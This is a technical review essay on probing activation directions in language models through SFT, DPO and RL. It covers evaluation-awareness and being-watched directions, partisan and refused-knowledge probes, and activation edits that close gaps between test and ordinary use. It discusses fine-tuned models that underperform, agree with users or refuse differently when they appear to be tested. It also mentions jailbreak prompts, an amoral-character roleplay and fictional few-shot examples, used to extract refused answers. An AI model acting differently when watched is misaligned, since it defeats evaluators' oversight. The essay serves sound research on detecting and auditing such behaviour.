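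The author later added a correction based on contrasts that should be unrelated to these behaviours, such as the placement of objects on a shelf, the weather and public transport. The gap for transport grew 4.09-fold from the base to the final model, compared with 2.76-fold for emergencies. The transport gap was also larger in absolute terms in talkie's final model, at 278.6 against 204.1. The author therefore withdrew the claim that the growth is specific to the framings. The emergency contrast stood out from the unrelated ones only after SFT. The control run didn't include the contrast for being watched, so the rise from 0.139 to 0.508 has no baseline.

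According to the correction, the move to later layers is unaffected because it compares the framings with one another. But the move may not be specific to framing. Tuning might push all kinds of differences towards the last layers, where the model prepares its next token, and the post doesn't report where the gaps for shelves, weather and transport peaked. The late-layer reading for authority was also weaker with prompts in period language than with modern medical prompts, and the author accepts that vocabulary explains some of the apparent move.

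It is also hard to attribute the changes to DPO. Separating its effect from that of SFT requires measurements at talkie's SFT checkpoint, which the author describes as noisy. The author attributes the increase for being watched almost entirely to DPO, but that increase was measured between the base and final models.

The weight changes were large compared with those in GPT-2. At every layer, talkie's MLP weights changed four to six times as much from SFT to the final model as from base to SFT. The largest component of the SFT change at layer 5 had a cosine of about 0.94 with a probe direction for authority. For the later change, the cosine was below 0.17 at every layer. The author infers that SFT added the authority direction to the weights and DPO moved its effect elsewhere. Repeating the calculation for the unrelated contrasts would help test this, since layer 5 might respond similarly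 to many kinds of text.

Three interventions on the final model then tested whether talkie uses these directions. Each one removed a direction and measured the change in the probability that the model would comply with a request. An intervention counted as a success only if the change was large enough, differed from the effect of random directions, and reversed when the direction was added instead.

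| Direction | Layer | Change in probability of complying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority, pooled | 37 | −0.003 | Below the noise level |
| Authority, by level | 22 | +0.092 | Within the range for random directions, and no reversal |
| Being watched | 15 | +0.163 | Below the average for random directions, and no reversal |

At layer 15, which is especially sensitive, a change of the same length in any direction moved the probability of complying by 16 to 27 percentage points. The post concludes that the direction that best detects a framing is not the one the model uses. The failures fit that conclusion, but they could also mean that the intervention was too disruptive to reveal a moderate effect. Either way, the large gaps can't be treated as evidence of control. The only intervention that passed all three tests was on a version of OLMo-3-7B whose name, RL-Zero-Code, suggests reinforcement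 learning on code, so its success can't be credited to DPO.

The author used OLMo-3-7B to compare stages more cleanly. The checkpoints are base, SFT and the final model after RLVR. There is no separate DPO checkpoint, so the last step combines DPO with reinforcement learning. Six of eight contrasts moved to layers 25 to 27. The evaluation gap shrank during post-training, whereas it had grown in talkie. The smaller gap is consistent with the improvement in AUROC that Heidari and colleagues found, because two groups can become easier to separate if the scatter within each group shrinks more than the gap does.

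The post lists OLMo-3-7B as having 28 layers, which is probably wrong. Heidari and colleagues steered every fourth layer of this model from 0 to 28, which fits a model with 32 layers. With 32 layers, the peaks at layers 25 to 27 would be at 78% to 84% of the model's depth rather than 89% to 96%, which would weaken the claim that post-training pushes most contrasts past 80% depth in both model families. If the sweep covered only 28 layers, it would also have missed any peak in the last four.

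To support the evaluation result, the author cites work by Aranguri and Bloom from May 2026 as evidence that, after SFT, OLMo 3 32B Think's output already shows awareness of being tested and that DPO amplifies this. That finding concerns the model's output, so it can't confirm a change in talkie's activations. In the replies that Heidari and colleagues scored, the increase at DPO was only from 3.37% to 3.83%, and the increase at the Think stage was much larger. The two studies may differ in their prompts or in what they count as awareness.

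### Behaviour at the DPO stage

DPO can change a model's behaviour a great deal, whether or not it changes the directions. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tests language models for goal displacement, in which they give advice that neglects what the user was trying to achieve. In OLMo-2 7B, the rate for one type of displacement was 52.3% in both the base model and the SFT model, and 13.8% after DPO. Across all the benchmark's trap prompts, the rate was 30.8% in the base model, barely changed after SFT, and fell to 7.7% after DPO.

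SFT affected OLMo 3's activations more than any other stage, but the whole improvement on this benchmark came with DPO. If DPO left the representation of the user's feelings and goals as stable as the valence direction, it must have changed how the model uses that representation. However, the benchmark didn't probe the activations, and Berg and Kaiser measured valence in a different model from the 7B one tested here. Fitting probes to the SFT and DPO checkpoints on the benchmark's prompts would be a fairly easy way to link the two kinds of evidence.

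DPO's effect on behaviour isn't always large or lasting. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) used about 7,680 trials per stage to measure how far OLMo 3 distinguishes sources with coherent descriptions of their methods from those with incoherent ones. It also measured how well the model distinguishes genuine from fabricated statistics.

| Stage | Coherent or incoherent methods | Genuine or fabricated statistics |
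|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| DPO | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| RLVR 3.0 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| RLVR 3.1 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

The paper describes the improvement in the middle column as monotonic, but the score falls at the DPO stage. The 95% intervals for SFT (0.42 to 0.47) and DPO (0.37 to 0.42) only just meet, so the drop is probably real. Later reinforcement learning more than reverses it. Someone who compared only the SFT checkpoint with the finished model would see a gain of 0.17 and could easily credit it wrongly to DPO.

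## Political leaning and refused facts in tuned chat models

Two studies test whether tuning removes linear directions that encode something other than framing. One direction separates texts by their author's party, so it reflects what a text says. The others predict the information a model holds about things such as countries and occupations. Neither study keeps the facts fixed while changing how they are presented, so the numbers can't be applied to framing. The logic of the tests still applies, because both studies test whether a direction survives tuning that stops the model from expressing what the direction encodes.

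### A partisan direction fitted after tuning

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) derives its political direction from 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Tam trained a logistic regression at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to predict the author's party from the last token's activation. The AUROC rose from 0.53 in the earliest layer to above 0.92 by layer 14, and was 0.935 at layer 18 under cross-validation. When asked directly, the model named the right party for only 64.4% of the tweets.

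The paper doesn't mention keeping all of a member's tweets in the same fold, so part of the probe's success may come from recognising individual authors. The difference of means at layer 18 scored only 0.715. Tam takes this as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions, but the logistic-regression weights are also a single direction. The mean difference more likely scored lower because it picks up unrelated variation, which logistic regression learns to discount, as Marks and Tegmark describe.

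To compare the tuned model with the base model, Tam (2026) wrote 84 sentence openings for *The Neutral Mask*, ranging from "Abortion access in America should be" to "The best way to cook a steak is". Tam gave all of them to both models and projected the models' layer-18 activations onto the direction from the tuned model. Positive scores are on the Republican side.

| Measure over 84 prompts | Base model | Tuned model |
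|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Lowest and highest score | −0.500 and 1.253 | −0.011 and 0.388 |

The outputs also changed. The base model continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the Foundation's voice, while the tuned model described the organisation and listed its positions. Tam concludes that tuning compressed the partisan signal and disconnected it from the output without removing it.

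Tam never fitted the direction on the base model, and acknowledges that without such a probe the base model's scores can't be read as partisan. Any activation has some component along any vector, so a wide spread of base scores is not evidence of a partisan representation. The study therefore shows that party is decodable after tuning, but not that the same direction encoded party before tuning.

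The tweets' own scores suggest that something else is involved. In the tuned model, Republican tweets average 0.080 with a standard deviation of 0.097, and Democratic tweets average −0.086. If tweets and prompts are on the same scale, the base model's highest score is 12 standard deviations above the average Republican tweet. The tuned model's average prompt also scores higher than the average Republican tweet, although the model's replies are balanced. Tam attributes most of that offset to a constant and to a feature for formal, numbered writing, and none of it to partisan policy.

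Prompt format may explain some of the compression. The tuned model's outputs read like chat replies (one includes an offer to "provide a neutral summary"), which suggests that its prompts were in the chat template. If they were, and if Tam again used the last token, every prompt to the tuned model ended with the same template tokens, while the base model's prompts ended in different words. That difference alone would narrow the spread. Running the tuned model without the template would show how much the template narrows it.

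### Did tuning cut the link to the output?

Tam's causal evidence uses the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the tweets' activations. Five features fired almost entirely on one party's tweets. These five fired on a few of the 84 prompts in the base model and on none in the tuned model. The tuned model still has these features, though, since the tweets activated them there. One of the five also fired in the base model on prompts about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car.

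Tam then steered both models at layer 18 on 12 prompts. With a feature for anti-Biden rhetoric added, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model described their aims neutrally. The partisan score moved by the same amount in both models, which Tam reads as a representation that still responds while the text no longer does. But the equal shifts follow from arithmetic. For a feature vector $d$, partisan direction $\omega$ and strength $\alpha$,

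$$(h+\alpha d)\cdot\omega-h\cdot\omega=\alpha\,d\cdot\omega$$

whatever the activation $h$ is, so the shift contains no information about either model.

The features are also poor substitutes for the partisan direction. At a strength of 6, the anti-Biden feature moved the score by 1.46, while the full direction moved it by 12. If the two steering vectors had equal length, their cosine similarity is about 0.12, so nearly all of the feature's vector is orthogonal to the partisan direction.

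Steering with the full direction did change the tuned model's output in Tam's earlier paper. The model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer health system when steered left, and with a prediction of a nightmare for taxpayers when steered right. But it opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way it was steered, and some completions still had a partisan slant after the direction was removed.

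So "severed" overstates the break in the link, and Tam accepts that strong enough steering can reactivate partisan text. The difference between the two experiments could come from the steering direction, its strength, or the format. The format could matter because the earlier completions read like fragments of news articles, some with bylines, and Maczan's disclaimers show how much the chat template can change a tuned model's replies. Both papers rely on example outputs and don't report how often steering changed the stance.

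### What DPO contributed to Llama 3

*The Neutral Mask* credits RLHF in its subtitle, but Meta used DPO to preference-tune these models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO stage used $\beta=0.1$ and an extra loss term that keeps the preferred answers likely. Meta also tried reinforcement learning and found that DPO needed less compute and performed better.

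This makes the comparison more relevant to DPO, but the comparison still doesn't isolate DPO's effect, because human preferences also shaped the SFT data. For each prompt, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers from its latest chat model and used a reward model trained on human preferences to pick the best one for SFT. In later rounds, Meta also used system prompts to steer these answers towards the desired tone and style, so the balanced tone that Tam observed could easily have come from SFT. Even an SFT checkpoint from the last round would carry some influence from earlier DPO, because its training data came from models that had already been through DPO. Meta also averaged models from different runs at each stage.

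The ambiguity is less of a problem when a direction persists. Any training stage could have caused a change between the base and final models, but a direction that is still in place at the end has survived every stage, including six rounds of DPO. Showing this requires a probe trained on the base model.

### Why a transferred probe is stronger evidence

If a fresh probe, trained on the tuned model, succeeds, the property is decodable there, but tuning may have replaced the old direction with a new one. The property may also be so easy to infer from the words that a new classifier would find it in almost any model. A probe trained on the base model can succeed on the tuned model only if the two groups still separate along the direction it learned before tuning. In the "moved" case of the two-entry model, the fresh probe scored 0.998 and the base-model probe scored 0.5.

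Suppose the group means are 4 standard deviations apart in both models, with equal scatter in every direction. If the old and new gaps have a cosine of $c$, the new means are only $4c$ standard deviations apart along the old probe's direction, and the probe's AUROC is $\Phi(4c/\sqrt2)$. Two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, which gives an AUROC of 0.52. A cosine of 0.72, the value for the evaluation direction before and after SFT in OLMo 3 7B, gives an AUROC of 0.98. Successful transfer is therefore strong evidence against a wholly new direction, but the direction could still have rotated by 44 degrees. A transferred probe also needs a random baseline, because real activations don't scatter equally in every direction and Noël's random directions scored above chance.

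If the transferred probe fails, a fresh probe is still needed to tell a moved direction from an erased one.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B with true and false statements. They trained difference-of-means probes on five data sets and tested them on a sixth. The table shows the probes' accuracy on the tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

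| Test statements | Probe from tuned model | Probe from base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 94.65% | 95.91% |
| Spanish–English translations | 95.18% | 98.94% |
| Inventors | 88.73% | 92.18% |
| Classes of animals | 98.75% | 96.46% |
| Symbols of elements | 96.18% | 95.13% |
| General facts | 82.47% | 80.86% |

The base model's truth probes average 93.2% on the tuned model, and the tuned model's own probes average 92.7%, so the base model's direction worked just as well. It was also about as effective for steering the tuned model between "TRUE" and "FALSE". This shows that the truth direction persisted through a tuning process that included DPO, and it is much better evidence of persistence than the partisan scores from the same pair of models.

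Du and colleagues found the opposite for refusal. Removing the tuned model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction only lowered them to 95%. Tuning trains refusal directly, which may be why its direction changed more. But the transfer test used steering, so it doesn't show whether the base direction could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests.

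Feature dictionaries also tend to transfer from base models to chat models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that base-model dictionaries reconstructed chat activations only 7% to 8% worse across pairs from three model families, but another study found poor reconstruction in the first-generation Gemma 2B.

### Facts that chat models refuse to state

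Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested transfer on numbers that chat models often decline to give, such as the average IQ in a country or the share of people in an occupation with a criminal record. They examined only what the model would say, not whether the numbers were true. They used the tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Yi-6B, with questions about 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people.

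1. They obtained each tuned model's number with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round refusals. One version gave five worked examples about fictional entities, and the other told the model to play an amoral character.
2. They gave the model a neutral sentence, "This document describes" followed by the entity's name, and recorded the last token's activation at every layer.
3. They trained a linear regression to predict the number from the activation. Its score was the correlation between predictions and answers on held-out entities, at the best layer.
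4. For the transfer test, they trained the regression on the base model's activations and answers, then applied it unchanged to the tuned model's activations. They compared the predictions with the tuned model's jailbroken answers.

Probes trained on the tuned Gemma 2 9B reached correlations of about 0.7 for most properties of occupations, and some exceeded 0.9. Correlations were lower for the two smaller models, though many were around 0.6. Correlations for a country's average IQ could exceed 0.8 in all three models.

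Probes from the base models did about as well as the tuned models' own probes on many properties, most reliably for countries. They often failed for political leaders and invented people. In many of these cases the tuned model's own probe had also done poorly, so there was little to transfer. Where only the transferred probe failed, tuning may have moved the direction or changed the model's answers. The probe was trained to predict the base model's numbers, so it will look wrong if the tuned model gives different ones. Transfer was also less reliable when the answers came from the amoral-character jailbreak.

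Correlation, like AUROC, doesn't change when every prediction shifts by the same amount. A probe that overestimated every IQ by 20 points would still score 1, so these results are compatible with a tuning shift that is the same for every entity. Another limitation is that the models refused some questions more often than others. For occupations, the transfer worked best for IQ and the percentage of women. Gemma 2 9B refused 80% of the IQ questions but only 10% of those about the percentage of women, so the latter is barely a case of refused knowledge.

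Shrivastava and Holtzman also tested whether the decoded values match the tuned models' judgements in another form. They asked which of two entities ranks higher on a property, for 15,000 random pairs per property, and turned the answers into a score $s_i$ for each entity with the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(i\text{ ranks above }j)=\sigma(s_i-s_j)$$

For Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between these scores and the predictions of the tuned model's own probes exceeded 0.7 for both the IQ of occupations and their percentage of women. This does not establish the paper's conclusion that the model actively uses the decoded information, because the comparisons ask for the same facts as the original questions and also needed a jailbreak. A model that answers consistently would produce the correlation whether or not it relies on the direction the probe found. A direct test would be to steer along that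 direction and check whether the rankings change.

### Where in the prompt a direction survives

Persistence can also depend on which token the probe is applied to. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for the authorship of a text on base and final checkpoints from six model families. At the tokens of the text itself, moving a probe between checkpoints lowered $d'$, the gap between classes in standard deviations, by an average of at most 0.15 at every depth. Starting from a $d'$ of 2, a loss of 0.15 would lower the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.90. The largest loss for a single model and layer was 0.54, in the top layers of OLMo 2.

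After post-training, even probes trained and tested on the same checkpoint did worse at the last position, where the model forms its answer, on at least one set of texts in four of the six model families. The information was harder to read there than before, but still easy to read at the tokens of the text itself.

Many of the framing experiments, including those on moral dilemmas, probe only the last token. If framing behaves like authorship, the framing could appear weaker at that token after tuning even though the prompt tokens still encode it as clearly as before. Testing both old and newly trained probes on the prompt tokens and the last token would show whether tuning has removed the framing or whether it just reaches the answer less clearly.

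## Changing the framing direction on purpose

*Routing Subspaces* (2026), by the group behind the moral-dilemma experiment, targets a framing direction deliberately, unlike the tuning described so far. It studies models that fine-tuning has caused to behave differently in tests and in ordinary use. It finds a direction that separates the two framings in the fine-tuned model, edits the activations along it and checks whether the difference in behaviour disappears. Two of its three authors, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), list the paper in *Whose Effect Is It?* as due to appear at the NeurIPS conference.

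The submission reports that the edit narrowed the behavioural gap in ten of twelve model-behaviour combinations. Konrad (2026) counted eleven in an earlier working paper, *A Fine-Tuning-Installed Routing Subspace Controls Eval vs Deploy Behavior Across Model Families*, probably by including a setting where the gap fell by only 0.013.

The twelve settings are four instruction-tuned models with three behaviours each.

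| Behaviour | Test framing | Ordinary-use framing | Rate measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underperforming | A science question as a capability test | The same question as a user's query | Correct answers |
| Agreeing with the user | A factual question alone | The question with the user's preferred answer | Answers that match the preference |
| Refusing | A sensitive request from an auditor | A casual request from a user | Compliance |

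The gap is the rate under ordinary use minus the rate under test. Only the first behaviour comes close to a pure change of framing, because in the second, one version contains information that the other lacks.

### A new direction, and perhaps the old one too

The direction is the difference of means at the last token of the prompt. Fine-tuning made the gap between the means 4.9 to 10.4 times as long in Gemma-2-2B, depending on the layer, and 3.5 to 4.1 times as long in Phi-3-mini, a fifth model used for some checks. The cosine between the directions before and after fine-tuning was below 0.19 in every case. Fine-tuning that targets a framing can therefore change the geometry far more than ordinary DPO, which hardly turned the evaluation direction in OLMo 3 (a cosine of at least 0.998).

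The authors conclude that fine-tuning created the direction and did not simply amplify an existing one. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that the old direction disappeared. If $d_0$ is the gap before fine-tuning and $d_1$ the gap after, the share of the old gap that remains along its original direction is

$$\frac{d_1\cdot d_0}{\lVert d_0\rVert^2}=\frac{\lVert d_1\rVert}{\lVert d_0\rVert}\cos\theta$$

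where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the old gap alone and adds a perpendicular component that makes the total eight times as long. The share is then 1, and the cosine is 1/8, or 0.125. So a low cosine is what we would expect even if the old separation had survived intact, because the new component dominates the difference of means. In Phi-3-mini, the share can be at most $4.1\times0.19\approx0.78$, so there the old gap did lose at least a fifth of its length along its original direction. Testing a probe from the earlier checkpoint would show how well the old direction still works in each model.

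The direction was fitted on one set of questions and tested on another, but both sets use the same fixed templates. Most of a test-framing direction can be specific to the wording of the prompts used to fit it, so the results may not hold for tests phrased in other ways.

### Removing a coordinate and reflecting it

The intervention changes each activation's component along the unit direction $\hat d$ by an amount that depends on a dose $\lambda$:

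$$h'=h-\lambda(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h'\cdot\hat d=(1-\lambda)(h\cdot\hat d)$$

At a dose of 1, the component becomes zero, which is ordinary projection removal. At a dose of 2, the component changes sign, so 4 becomes −4. This reflection removes nothing. Two groups that were 4 apart along $\hat d$ are still 4 apart, in the opposite order, and a newly trained probe separates them as well as before. The main results use a dose of 2.

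The model's behaviour did not depend linearly on the coordinate. If it had, a dose of 1 would have closed the gap and a dose of 2 would have reversed it. The table gives accuracy on 600 prompts per framing for the underperforming Gemma-2-2B.

| Intervention | Dose | Test framing | Ordinary use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.163 | 0.447 | 0.283 |
| On test prompts only | 0.5 | 0.213 | 0.447 | 0.233 |
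| On test prompts only | 1 | 0.440 | 0.447 | 0.007 |
| On test prompts only | 2 | 0.460 | 0.447 | −0.013 |
| On both | 2 | 0.460 | 0.463 | 0.003 |
| Direction added to ordinary-use prompts | 2 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.000 |

A threshold would explain all of these rows. Suppose the coordinate averages 4 for test prompts and 0 for ordinary ones, and the model underperforms when the coordinate is above about 2.

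1. Half a dose brings test prompts down to 2, where only some of them escape the threshold.
2. A full dose brings them to 0, and accuracy recovers.
3. A double dose sends them to −4 and leaves ordinary prompts at 0. Both are below the threshold, so the gap stays closed.
4. Adding 4 to the ordinary prompts takes them over the threshold, and the model underperforms on them too.

In this example, the double dose leaves the framing perfectly readable and removes only its effect on the answer. A separate check at layer 17 supports this interpretation. Removing the component eliminated the measured separation between the framings, while reflecting it kept the separation but reversed its sign.

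The last row is the best evidence that the coordinate controls behaviour, because adding the direction reproduced the test-framed accuracy exactly. But the paper defines the direction as ordinary use minus test, so adding it should have moved the prompts away from the test framing. According to a footnote, the data files swap the text's labels for the two framings, which may explain the sign. The sign doesn't affect removal or reflection, because replacing $\hat d$ with $-\hat d$ leaves the formula unchanged.

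A dose of 1 comes closer to erasure. It makes the two means equal on the prompts used to fit the direction, which is the condition for linear guarding at that layer. But the means on new prompts may still differ slightly, and later layers may recover the framing from the rest of the prompt. Training a new probe at those layers would test whether they do.

### What happened when the gap closed

The next table gives the gap before and after reflection in all twelve settings. Each figure comes from 200 questions for underperforming, 120 for agreeing and only 28 for refusing.

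| Model | Underperforming | Agreeing | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.298 → −0.008 | 0.496 → 0.308 | 0.321 → 0.011 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.510 → 0.145 | 0.692 → 0.679 | 0.611 → −0.007 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.558 → 0.273 | 0.708 → 0.221 | 0.796 → 0.011 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.418 → 0.068 | 0.625 → 0.625 | 0.539 → 0.264 |

In a repeat of the first experiment with five random seeds, the mean gap fell from 0.240 to 0.024, and the smallest reduction was 0.130. The result therefore doesn't depend on one lucky training run.

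The edit changed behaviour under ordinary use by only 1.5 percentage points on average and 6.1 at most, so the gaps closed because behaviour under test moved towards behaviour in ordinary use. This direction is useful for an audit. Qwen complied with 3.6% of the auditor-style requests before the edit and 78.5% after it, so testing the edited model showed how the original behaved for ordinary users.

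The agreement results are harder to interpret. In all four models, the ordinary-use rate equals the gap, so the rate under the test framing must have been zero. After the edit, Qwen's rate under that framing rose to 0.487. If the rates follow the paper's definitions, Qwen gave the user's preferred answer almost half the time when the prompt didn't mention a preference, so it can't have been agreeing with the user. The edit may have triggered an answer pattern that fine-tuning had attached to the other type of prompt.

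An average gap near zero can also hide large gaps on individual questions. In Gemma-2-2B's refusal setting, the average fell to 0.011, but about 9 of the 16 questions that had shown a clear gap still had one larger than 0.2 in either direction, so gaps with opposite signs must have cancelled. The other near-zero results look more reliable. For example, in Qwen's refusal setting, 84% of the questions that had shown a clear gap reached the level of the better framing, and none kept a large gap.

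### How specific is the effect?

Most of the controls use a dose of 1. Removing a random direction changed the gap by at most 0.005 in all twelve settings. In the underperforming Gemma-2-2B, it changed the gap from 0.283 to 0.287. In the same model, removing a direction outside the chosen layers left a gap of 0.307 at layer 6 and 0.273 at layer 22, and adding the framing direction to the test prompts left a gap of 0.277.

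Removing a random direction is a weak control, though. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 entries, so their component along a random direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 2%, of their length. Removing so little would rarely change anything. Adding a random vector of the same length as the framing vector is a fairer comparison. This lowered ordinary-use accuracy by 5 points, compared with 28 points for the framing vector.

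The most convincing control uses directions for other real distinctions: concrete versus abstract, emotional versus neutral, formal versus casual, and maths versus science. Reflecting each of these on test prompts in the same layers kept accuracy within 0.012 of its starting value, while reflecting the framing direction raised it to 0.46. So the effect isn't a general response to disturbing any meaningful direction.

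Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest comparing such effects with the effect of replacing the whole activation with the one from the other prompt. For small changes, they prove that the effects of swapping orthogonal parts of an activation add up to the effect of swapping all of it. If swapping one direction has a larger effect than swapping everything, swapping the other directions must have the opposite effect on the answer. In that case, the large effect depends partly on how the researcher chose the direction.

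This often happens with distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction to change the output. Its effect was typically two to three times that of swapping the whole activation on the CausalGym benchmark, and three times in one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's own tests, on movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Training the direction to match the effect of the whole swap, instead of rewarding any larger effect, removed most of the excess.

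Methods that choose a direction without looking at its effect, including the difference of means, rarely have this problem. Their effect exceeded that of swapping the whole activation in only 94 of 1,627 comparisons where the whole swap had a substantial effect. *Routing Subspaces* chooses its direction this way, which counts in its favour. But a reflection can move a coordinate further than swapping the two prompts would. Comparing the reflection's effect with that of swapping whole activations between the two framings would show how much of the framing's natural effect passes through that coordinate.

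### The two failures

The edit had no effect on agreement in Llama-3-8B and almost none in Gemma-2-9B. The paper gives two possible reasons. The framing may occupy several dimensions, so editing one coordinate isn't enough, or the edit may be at the wrong layers.

They had a way to locate the right layers, at least for underperforming. They replaced the attention outputs in a few layers of the fine-tuned model with those from the model before fine-tuning, then measured what share of the lost accuracy returned, as in the patching of the moral dilemmas.

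In Gemma-2-2B, no single layer recovered more than 0.35, but layers 14 to 17 together recovered 0.94. The reported windows recovered 1.00 in Llama, 0.82 in Qwen (0.94 with one earlier layer added) and 0.58 in Gemma-2-9B. The main experiment edited windows fixed in advance at a similar relative depth, which didn't always match the reported ones. In Llama, layers 14 to 17 gave full recovery, but the edit was at layers 17 to 20.

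The authors then tried five windows for each failed setting, using new samples of 50 questions for fitting and 50 for testing.

| Model | Layers | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 21–24 | 0.670 | 0.300 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23–26 (main experiment) | 0.670 | 0.390 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14–17 | 0.570 | 0.370 |
| Llama-3-8B | 17–20 (main experiment) | 0.570 | 0.550 |

The other windows didn't reduce the gap in either model. The authors conclude that the original window was slightly too late for Gemma-2-9B. But the original window reduced the gap by 0.280 in this test and by only 0.013 in the main experiment, with the same model, layers and dose. This difference is larger than the improvement from moving the window, and the paper doesn't explain it. The result evidently depends on something else, perhaps the questions used to fit the direction.

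The paper concludes that the framing needs more than one dimension in Llama, since no window of layers closed the gap. This is possible, but the only window that helped is the one where patching had fully restored accuracy for the other behaviour, so part of the failure probably came from the choice of layers. The patching test couldn't settle the question for agreement, because Llama's gap on the test's 48 prompts was only 0.021. Fitting two or three directions at layers 14 to 17 would directly test whether the framing needs more than one dimension.

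A permanent version of the removal changes the weights so that four layers can no longer write anything along $\hat d$. This closed the gap for refusal in Qwen and for underperforming in Gemma-2-2B. For underperforming in Llama, it lowered the gap only from 0.425 to 0.400, although editing the activations in the same layers had worked well. The weight change may be less effective because it doesn't remove what earlier layers have already written along $\hat d$.

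### Valign: projecting out several directions

Hwang and colleagues try to make the decisions of ordinary instruction-tuned models less sensitive to framing. Their benchmark, FRAGILE, covers moral dilemmas, medical triage, Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. It uses three kinds of framing. Value framing retells the scenario to emphasise a particular value, temporal framing describes the options in terms of short-term or long-term consequences, and vividness framing turns an option into a scene of action.

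They first record which of two options a model prefers, then frame the scenario or the options in favour of the other one. The flip rate is the share of decisions that change. The overall rate was 28.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, 21.9% for Mistral-7B and 32.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. (The abstract gives 28.6% as the average, but it matches the Llama figure. The average of the three is 27.6%.)

A flipped decision isn't always a mistake, because reframing a prompt can also change its facts. In one of the paper's examples, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which no longer tells the reader that the post is harmful. Temporal framing can change whether help arrives this week or in a few months, which matters particularly in medical triage. It flipped 78.8% of Llama's triage decisions, and some of those flips may be reasonable. Vividness preserves the facts better,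 but it flipped no more decisions than a plain paraphrase did.

Valign, the proposed remedy, works at one layer, 60% to 70% of the way through the model.

1. Ask the model which values it bases its decisions on, with a system prompt that tells it to set aside urgency, vividness and emotional pull.
2. Take the last token's activation, remove variation due to style and scale the result to length 1. This is the value direction $\hat w$.
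3. For each scenario, subtract the unframed activation from the activation under each of four framings: high vividness, low vividness, short term and long term.
4. Find the four leading principal components of these differences, $\hat v_1$ to $\hat v_4$.
5. For each new decision, put the same system prompt first and add $\alpha\hat w$ to the last token's activation.
6. Remove the result's components along the four framing directions.

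The last two steps together give

$$h'=(h+\alpha\hat w)-\sum_{i=1}^{4}\big[(h+\alpha\hat w)\cdot\hat v_i\big]\hat v_i$$

The table compares this with a prompt that instructs the model to judge objectively.

| Model | No intervention | Objective-judgement prompt | Valign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 13.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 21.1% |

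Asking for reasoning before the decision also raised the flip rate, as did an existing steering method. Hwang and colleagues conclude that simple interventions amplify framing. But with two options, a framed answer unrelated to the original one would differ from it 50% of the time. The reasoning prompt produced flip rates near 50% even for vividness, which flipped only 8.6% of Mistral's decisions without the prompt, so it may have made the answers erratic in general. Testing plain paraphrases under the same prompt would show whether framing causes the additional flips.

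Valign's improvement is more consistent. Flip rates from a test on Llama that leaves out one component at a time show which components contribute to it.

| Version | Value | Temporal | Vividness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 39.9% | 30.2% | 17.4% |
| Full Valign | 12.8% | 13.3% | 13.4% |
| Without the projection | 11.9% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| Without the system prompt | 23.7% | 39.0% | 31.1% |
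| Without the value direction | 28.7% | 12.5% | 13.2% |

The projection's four directions came from temporal and vividness framing. It makes a large difference for those two framings and none for value framing, which is decent evidence that it acts on them in particular. But part of its effect is to offset harm from the other interventions. Without the projection, the system prompt and value direction raise temporal flips well above the rate with no intervention. The projection and value direction also make results worse without the system prompt. So removing framing directions can't alone explain the reduction from 30.2% to 13.3%.

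The result also does not show that the framing was erased. Principal components capture the directions along which the differences vary most, so a shift common to all four framings can remain if the calculation first subtracts the average difference, as it normally does. Valign also edits only the last token at one layer, and later layers can copy the framing again from the earlier tokens. The flip rates measure a weaker effect of framing on decisions, but a probe could still detect the framing.

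Flip rates are also limited because a model whose decisions didn't depend on the scenario would never flip. Llama's flip rate with Valign is below the roughly 20% that plain paraphrases cause without Valign, so Valign seems to stabilise answers in general. Changing a relevant fact and checking that the decision changes would show whether the model's decisions still depend on the content.

### Choosing preference pairs with a probe

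Another way to act on a direction is to use a probe to choose which answers DPO trains the model to prefer. A self-published experiment did this with Qwen3.6-27B, using one probe for made-up facts and another for weak reasoning. Neither probe concerns framing, but the experiment compared the original probes with newly trained ones at every stage, and a study of framing would have to do the same.

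The preferred answer in each pair was the one that scored lower on both probes. Training ran for 200 steps. On held-out pairs, the original probes' AUROC stayed at about 0.50 for made-up facts and 0.34 for reasoning. The AUROC of a new probe, trained at each checkpoint to separate made-up from correct answers, rose from 0.472 to 0.528. According to the write-up, the model learned along a direction that the original probes couldn't detect.

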